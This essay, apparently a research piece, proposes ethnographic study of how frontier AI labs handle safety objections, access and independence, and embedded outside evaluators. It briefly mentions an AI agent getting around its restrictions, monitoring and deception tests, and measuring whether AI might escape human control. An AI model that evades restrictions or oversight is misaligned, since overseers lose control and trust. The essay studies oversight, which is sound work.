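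Even brief observation can correct a wrong assumption. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to help a technology organization improve its responsible AI process, including its templates and checklists. After about 22 hours of observation and a few interviews, the researchers concluded that the bigger problem was practitioners' resistance to engaging with the process at all. In his introduction to Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Ranjit Singh described similar fieldwork among scientists, whom he follows through lab meetings, tool demonstrations and arguments over validation that their published results often leave out.

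### What people say and what they wrote

The researchers would still need interviews. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that interviews reveal what a practice means to people, but that researchers have to observe the practice itself. They recommend comparing what a leader does in a meeting with what the leader and others say happened. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on 22 interviews with people who attack models to find weaknesses, partly because much of this work is confidential. Interviews suited that study because it asked practitioners to explain their choices, but they would be a weak way to find out whether a successful attack had delayed a release.

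After a contested decision, the researchers should talk separately to the objector, the product manager and the executive within a day or two, and again six months later. Comparing these accounts with each other and with anything the company publishes is the best way to detect a practice that means one thing inside the company and another outside. A company may have good reason to leave out security details, so a difference isn't necessarily dishonest. It would be more revealing if the company announced a delay as a sacrifice for safety while an executive said privately that the model wasn't ready anyway.

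Drafts and chat archives show what people knew on a particular day, before they learned the outcome. Drafts can also show who removed a warning. Archives cover the time before the researchers arrived, which the other methods here can reach only through memory. But readers need to know how people in the organization used words.

Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Richard Feynman of the Presidential Commission was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the charts for the booster rockets. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, along with an official procedure that explained it. She also learned that a launch constraint required an extra review before each flight, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. Waivers therefore took more work than the word suggests, but they did not fix the booster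 joint.

Vaughan argues that when the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe", he was using an official category that also covered more than 700 other parts. She may go too far, since his phrase "of the highest order" sounds like more than a category. A researcher reading a lab's chat would have similar trouble with a word like "blocking", which one team might use for a real danger and another for a misspelled button label, so she would have to hear people use the word before she could interpret it.

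### What six failed objections would show

Even a handful of cases could help researchers tell a binding norm from an empty one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious objection changes the plan half the time under a binding norm and 5% of the time under an empty one. The researchers follow six serious objections, and none changes the plan. The chance of this is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, if the norm is binding, and 0.95^6, or about 74%, if it is empty. That outcome is therefore about 47 times as likely if the norm is empty.

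What the researchers should believe also depends on what they thought beforehand. If they had considered a binding norm four times as likely as an empty one, they should now consider an empty norm about 12 times as likely as a binding one. With one change of plan in six, the evidence would have favored the empty reading by only 2.5 to 1, and with two it would have favored the binding reading by nearly 8 to 1.

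The calculation assumes that the six cases are independent and that the researchers saw a fair sample of them. The table shows what happens if they later learn otherwise.

| What the researchers learn later | Corrected calculation | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|
| All six objections concerned one launch, and an executive rejected them together | 0.95 / 0.5 | Empty, by about 2 to 1 |
| They had heard about objections only from people who lost the argument | 1 / 1 | Neither |
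| Four other objections had led the team to fix the problem before the review | 0.5^10 / (0.05^4 × 0.95^6) | Binding, by more than 200 to 1 |

In the first case, the six objections count as only one. In the second, selection makes the evidence worthless, because people who lost would report six failures whether the norm was binding or empty. The last case is the most worrying for anyone who attends only formal reviews. A strong norm may lead teams to fix most problems early, so the disputes that reach the review are the ones the norm couldn't settle.

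The starting numbers are also open to dispute. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, an article on this kind of reasoning in qualitative research, warns that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but recommends the method for pinpointing where scholars disagree. A defender of the lab might say that even under a binding norm only 20% of serious objections should change a plan, because most have good answers. The same six failures would then favor the empty reading by less than 3 to 1. The two sides could at least debate the 20% figure, preferably before seeing the cases.

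Forty reviews without a delay don't show that a lab's reviews never cause delays. By a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases, the true rate of delay could still be as high as about 7.5%. A lab that delayed one release in 20 would have about a 13% chance of going through 40 reviews without a delay. If only five of the 40 decisions were contested, the researchers really have five cases, and with no delays in those five, they couldn't rule out a rate of 45%.

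### Comparing teams, labs and periods

Six cases from one team also can't show why the team behaves as it does. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, compared two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, as they prepared for a rule limiting surgical trainees to 80 hours of work a week. First-year trainees had been working about 120. In July 2002, a year before the rule took effect, both hospitals set up a night team and told the first-years to hand their unfinished routine work to it. Kellogg observed from three months before this change until a year after it.

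At first the change failed in both places. Some senior trainees on the night team "forgot" the tasks they had been given. Surgeons spent less time teaching first-years who tried to hand over work, so using the policy hurt the people it was meant to help. But by the end, first-years handed over routine work in 91% of the shift changes Kellogg tracked at Advent and in none of those at Bayshore.

The two hospitals had the same rule, similar programs and directors who supported the change. Neither required time sheets, because the accrediting body could have demanded to see them, so a researcher could not rely on records of working hours. Kellogg told MIT News that she had to be in the hospital every night between 6 and 11 p.m. to watch the shift changes. She saw 56 of the 101 she tracked and heard detailed reports of the rest soon afterwards.

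Kellogg attributes the difference between the hospitals to where their teams met. At Advent, each team ended the day in a private meeting that included every rank, and teams without opponents of the change used it to work out who would do what. Bayshore's teams met in a lounge where other people were working, and some members were usually missing. Advent also had more prestige, which might explain its success, but Kellogg points out that the whole hospital had that prestige, while the new practice started only on teams without opponents. The comparison between teams at Advent is therefore more convincing than the one between hospitals. Her later book covered a third hospital, and only one of the three cut its trainees' hours.

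A frontier lab has several teams working under one safety framework, so researchers could compare the teams in the same way. They might ask whether a team's evaluators, engineers and product managers ever meet without executives, and whether objections succeed more often on teams where they do.

Researchers who are already on site when a policy changes can compare what people do before and after. In July 2026, Anthropic cut the number of employees who see its full risk reports. Someone who had been observing since the spring could have recorded who challenged the reports, and on what subjects, before and after the cut. If the remaining readers raised the objections that others used to make, the change did little harm, but if those objections disappeared, the company lost a check on its own reports.

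Labs often rewrite their policies because they expect difficult decisions, so the cases after a change may be harder than those before it. Following a team that the new policy doesn't affect would help separate the policy's effect from that of harder cases. Comparisons between labs are the hardest to interpret, because labs differ in size, money and models. They would work best for a single narrow kind of event, such as the first day after an agent gets around its restrictions.

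### Could any result prove the interpretation wrong?

A skeptic may object that someone who looks for ritual will always find it. They can interpret applause at a talk as a sign that it united employees, or jokes about it as a way for employees to live with a decision they dislike. Kunda's study of Tech is open to this criticism. The legal scholar Steven Lubet made a broader complaint in Social Science Space (2018) that ethnographers largely lack a tradition of challenging one another's facts, while courts make mistakes but at least examine doubtful claims.

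Fieldworkers could answer much of this by writing down their predictions in advance. Researchers who preregister a study record a dated plan before they have the results. Haven and Van Grootel, in *Preregistering qualitative research*, explain that the practice depends on separating predictions from explanations that people come up with afterwards. Fieldworkers can't separate these so neatly, because what they see early on shapes what they look for later. They can still date each new prediction and leave it with someone outside the lab. Readers can then check what changed, as *Preregistration in Qualitative Research* did for 214 plans and the publications that followed.

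The predictions also have to differ from those a skeptic would make. Rae and colleagues borrow this test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought a line of research makes progress when it correctly predicts something unexpected. In a lab, the researchers could give one outside reader the test results, the schedule and the cost of a delay for each contested decision. A second reader would also get notes on who spoke, joked or went quiet in the meetings beforehand. Both would then predict whether the plan changed. If the second reader did no better over 30 cases, the ritual interpretation would have added nothing useful about decisions, and the researchers should report that.

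Fieldworkers can also look for cases that don't fit their explanation. Vaughan began her research believing that Challenger was a case of misconduct, in which managers had knowingly broken the rules. In the 13th month, she checked the three most controversial violations the Commission had alleged and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She writes that her hypothesis "went into the trash can". She based her new explanation on the same archive she had used to reject the old one, so it needed testing elsewhere. She later studied air traffic control. According to a biographical note with Vaughan (2024), this was her "negative case" because the system mostly gets things right. A researcher who has decided that a lab's reviews are empty should look hardest for a release that a review stopped.

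The sociologist Mitchell Duneier, quoted in *The ethics of ethnography* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2015), suggests imagining a trial for ethnographic malpractice. The witnesses would be the people whose knowledge least suits the researcher's argument. In a lab, these might be an engineer who says a review saved her from a terrible mistake and a product manager who says reviews have never delayed his work by a day. The researchers could interview both before publishing.

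Researchers should also let the people they studied respond. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), an ethnography of a project to make Hindi language models safer, reports that its researchers shared an early draft with Tattle, the organization they had studied, and used Tattle's comments to add nuance. Participants can correct facts and explain what a word meant, but neither their approval nor a company's annoyance proves whether an interpretation is right. Where researchers and participants still disagree, the researchers should publish both versions. They should also ask the evaluator and the executive for separate responses, because an evaluator is unlikely to contradict her boss in a joint one.

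## Getting access and keeping independence inside a secretive company

This fieldwork can't begin until a lab lets the researchers in, and labs have some good reasons to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A fieldworker who sat in on release reviews for a year would hear a lot of both kinds of information.

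### Why labs keep observers out

Her notes would also be worth stealing, and two anthropologists with laptops would be an easier target than METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has itself been attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

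Employees have their own reasons to be careful. Most have signed confidentiality agreements, and some have had a lot of money at stake. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

A lab's lawyers would worry that field notes could end up in court. American researchers have no general right to keep what their sources tell them confidential, as lawyers do with their clients. Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that it would keep their interviews secret until they died, but American courts made it hand some over for a murder investigation. California can fine a lab for violating its own safety framework, so notes on who first pointed out a violation, and when, could cost the lab money. Anthropic now has public shareholders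 too, so a fieldworker who knew about a delay before it was announced would have information that could move the share price.

Lab staff also read and answer what people write about them. Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin's criticism within two days, which Mowshowitz called "amazingly great". The reply was good for accuracy, but Calvin runs strategy at an advocacy group and expects such arguments. A junior evaluator who had confided in a researcher might not want her chief executive to dispute her account in public.

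### Studying up

In 1972 the American anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up". They had mostly studied poor and colonized people, and she wanted them to also study those who run banks, law firms and government agencies. She argued that a theory of society based only on its weaker members would be incomplete, and that citizens in a democracy need to know how the institutions that govern their lives work.

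Nader suggested turning familiar questions around, for example by asking why some people are so rich instead of why others are poor. A researcher in a lab might ask why an executive could ignore an evaluator's warning, rather than why the evaluator didn't repeat it.

Studying up also changes the method, because powerful people can say no. Nader thought anthropologists might have to value participant observation less and make more use of interviews and documents. Souleles (2018), in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, describes trying to watch private equity investors, who buy and sell whole companies, at work in their offices. He contacted 100 firms, and most never replied. Two showed some interest and then stopped replying.

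Studying a powerful company also changes the research ethics. *An Ethics for Working Up?*, an article on fieldwork and Japanese corporate scandals, points out that most discussions of ethics in anthropology assume that the researcher has more power than the people she studies. A frontier lab, however, has lawyers and can end the study. But the junior employees who talk to the researcher have little power over either her or the company, so a rule that protects "the subjects" may protect the company instead of them.

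### Four ways into a lab

| Route | What the researcher can see | What she can publish | What the lab can deny her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed researcher | Ordinary weeks, internal chat, and meetings that her job gives her a reason to attend | What her contract and her managers allow | Promotion, other teams' meetings, her job |
| Invited outsider | Whatever the agreement covers, sometimes almost as much as an employee | Her conclusions, and the evidence the lab doesn't remove | Particular meetings, documents, and another year of access |
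| Study from the edges | Former staff, contractors, conferences and court records, but few decisions as they happen | Nearly anything her sources can lawfully share | Interviews with current staff |
| Observer with a legal right of entry | Whatever the law lets her demand | Often very little, because the law may require secrecy | Little on paper, though staff can be slow and unhelpful |

The anthropologist Karen Ho entered Wall Street as an employee. Souleles recounts that she worked at an investment bank, though not as a banker, and later arranged interviews through the contacts she made there. An employee learns things that people would never think to tell a visitor. But a lab would want a researcher it hired to sign a confidentiality agreement on her first day, before she knew what she was promising not to reveal. She could study her colleagues secretly, but this would deceive them, and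 few university ethics boards would approve it.

Souleles ended up working from the edges of the industry. In his second year he went to conferences and followed investors on social media. In all, he recorded 103 interviews with 83 people and attended 16 events. He compares this to Sherry Ortner's "interface ethnography" in Hollywood, which relied on events where a closed group presents itself to the public. AI has many such events, including conferences, podcasts and congressional hearings. Lawsuits are another source of material. For example, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public some of the founders' emails and sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever, which no company would have shown a visiting researcher. But court records cover only the issues in dispute, and former staff have the biases described earlier.

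Observers with a legal right of entry are the hardest to refuse, but the public may learn the least from them. American bank supervisors can demand a bank's records but generally have to keep what they find confidential. They can also fail to act on it. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not done enough to make it fix its problems.

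An invited team is probably the best choice for the questions about contested decisions, because only people inside can see whether a plan changes. A colleague outside the team should interview former staff and contractors at the same time, so that the study can continue if the lab ends the team's access.

### What AI researchers say holds them back

Few people are trying any of these routes. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why the field does so little research on people. They recruited mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI and defined research on people broadly, to include experiments and surveys as well as fieldwork.

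Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Complying with ethics rules averaged 1.0, though it was higher among technical researchers. One interviewee had lost a large grant and dropped a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Fieldwork is especially slow because it depends on partnerships, and one interviewee said it might take ten times as long and produce a smaller study.

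Interviewees also described pressure from colleagues. Some advisers discouraged students from working with people at all. One student in a theoretical group feared that others would dismiss such studies as "woman" research. But respondents wanted to do field studies more than laboratory ones.

These numbers are weaker evidence about frontier labs than they appear. About 71% of respondents worked in universities, few were industry researchers, and the people who agreed to interviews were probably friendlier than average to research on people. Most respondents were also thinking of users, patients or members of the public when they rated how hard it was to find participants. Only OpenAI can let a researcher observe its release reviews, and extra time or money won't help her if it refuses.

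Interviewees pointed out that companies and nonprofits often have no formal ethics review for studies of people, which would directly affect research inside labs. One manager at a nonprofit gets around this by funding fellowships for university students, whose universities provide ethics review. A lab could also get this review by letting a university employ and supervise the researchers.

### The proposals for embedded evaluators

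In the fall of 2026, labs and legislators began to discuss letting outsiders in permanently, though to evaluate safety rather than to do ethnography. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training are aligned. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

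He also gave a reason for it. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the line as support for her argument that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

By October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings. Both reports are correct. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators stated their main conclusions about risk freely, but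 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. The same month, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes". Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that these outsiders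 would include government evaluators placed inside AI companies. The act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A legal right of entry would answer the strongest criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, which is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises this objection to the September commitment, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has said that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts lab staff.

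Gyges is right about the authority, but goes too far in concluding that the evaluators are no check at all. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also said that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reviewer trying to please the company probably would have left out.

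Secrecy may be the bigger problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so evaluators have to rely on judgment. The field can't develop standards if outsiders never see the evidence behind those judgments. According to METR's report, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

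### What an evaluator's report would leave out

An embedded evaluator and an ethnographer would have similar badges and attend some of the same meetings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak to employees, and look for blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the norms and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo had an interest in making this claim because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the claim fits the record of accidents.

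An evaluator and an ethnographer would report different things about the same lab. Suppose a safety framework requires an answer to every serious objection before release. An evaluator finds that staff raised three objections, that managers answered all three, and that the lab kept its commitment. An ethnographer might add that a fourth person had prepared an objection and dropped it after watching how the first three went. She would also want to know why the team had begun to call only certain problems "serious". Neither the dropped objection nor the narrower use of "serious" breaks a rule, so an evaluator checking compliance would have no obvious reason to report them.

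She would also study commitments that the lab rewrote before anyone could break them, and weeks with no incident to report. She would study the evaluators too. An excellent chapter could describe how METR and Anthropic's staff moved from ambiguous evidence to the word "low", though METR is badly placed to write it.

Ethnographers are much worse than evaluators at judging technical safeguards. They usually can't tell whether a monitoring system covers every training run or whether a test for deception is any good. A lab that had to choose between them should probably take the evaluators, because a technical fault can cause a disaster even if people discuss it honestly. But a lab could easily host both, and the evaluators could explain to an ethnographer which of the objections she heard were serious.

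### When people perform for the visitor

Staff may behave better because somebody is watching, as they did at the African hospital, where use of the surgical checklist rose when observers arrived. In a lab, a manager might thank an objector more warmly in front of a visitor, or move a difficult argument to a private chat. The researchers can check for this by comparing their first months with later ones and with archived decisions from before they came. They can also choose at short notice which meetings to attend. A long stay helps too, because a performance is much harder to keep up for a year, with a launch date approaching, than for a week.

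A long stay can weaken an observer's independence, because the observer makes friends. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 as an examiner placed inside Goldman Sachs, and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica reported in 2014 that the recordings showed her colleagues deferring to Goldman, and that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed rejected her account. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the risk to independence by keeping at least two resident inspectors at each plant and normally moving them after seven years at most.

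Two fieldworkers are also better than one, particularly if one spends most of her time with safety staff and the other with product teams. Each will come to like the people she works beside, so the two fieldworkers are likely to disagree about who was being unreasonable in a dispute. A third researcher, with no friends at the lab, could read their notes and check whose side was missing.

The lab may also gain from the study before anyone has read it. Its recruiters could cite the anthropologists' access as evidence that the company is open. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which superficial research on people creates an appearance of validity, and a study of safety culture could do the same for a company. A lab risks little by admitting researchers who can't publish anything awkward, so their presence shouldn't earn it much trust. The agreement could forbid the company to mention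 the study to recruits, investors or legislators until the results are out. The researchers should also publish a list of the meetings and documents they asked for and didn't get.

The labs that grant access will probably be the ones most confident of looking good, so a favorable study of one would be weak evidence about the others.

### Terms worth settling before the first day

The researchers should secure their right to publish before they start, while they can still walk away. METR's terms are a useful starting point, since they let a lab redact information but not hide that it has done so. An ethnographer needs stronger terms because her most important evidence is often embarrassing but not technically secret, such as the name of the committee that overruled an evaluator. The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as security details, computing power figures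 and personal information. It should also give the lab 30 days to request changes and send disagreements to an outside arbitrator.

Publishing about a year after the last observation would remove much of the commercial risk, because the lab would have replaced the models by then. But the findings may then describe a procedure that no longer exists, and a warning could come too late. The researchers should agree in advance whom they will tell if they see an immediate danger, first the lab's own safety staff, then the board or a regulator if nobody acts. They should report the danger even though doing so would change the decision they were studying. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report such dangers, so visiting researchers would need similar protection in their contract.

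Funding should come through a university or an independent foundation. Anthropic's own standard requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. This is a good standard, but hard to meet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

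Researchers need each employee's consent as well as the company's permission. If a manager welcomes the researchers, a junior evaluator may feel unable to refuse, so she should be able to opt out without her manager knowing. She should also be able to withdraw what she said until a fixed date shortly before publication. The company should not be able to do this. It may end the visit, but the researchers keep the notes they have already taken. An executive's official decisions deserve less protection than a private remark about being tired.

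An ethnographer has to be able to keep the confidentiality she promises. Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment, which suits evaluators who need its internal tools, but an ethnographer who kept her notes on a company laptop couldn't promise employees that their managers would never read them. She should keep her notes on a separate encrypted machine, store names elsewhere, and leave out technical details that the story doesn't need.

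Removing names will not hide people whose colleagues can recognize them from other details. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and a published account describes an objection raised by an evaluator who joined this year from a hospital. If 100 people work on evaluations, a fifth of them joined this year, and one in ten of those came from a hospital, only two people fit. Their colleagues will know which one it was. Changing the hospital to a university might protect her, but it could ruin the point if her medical training explains why she objected. The researchers should show her the passage before anyone else at the company sees it, and cut it if she still fears being identified.
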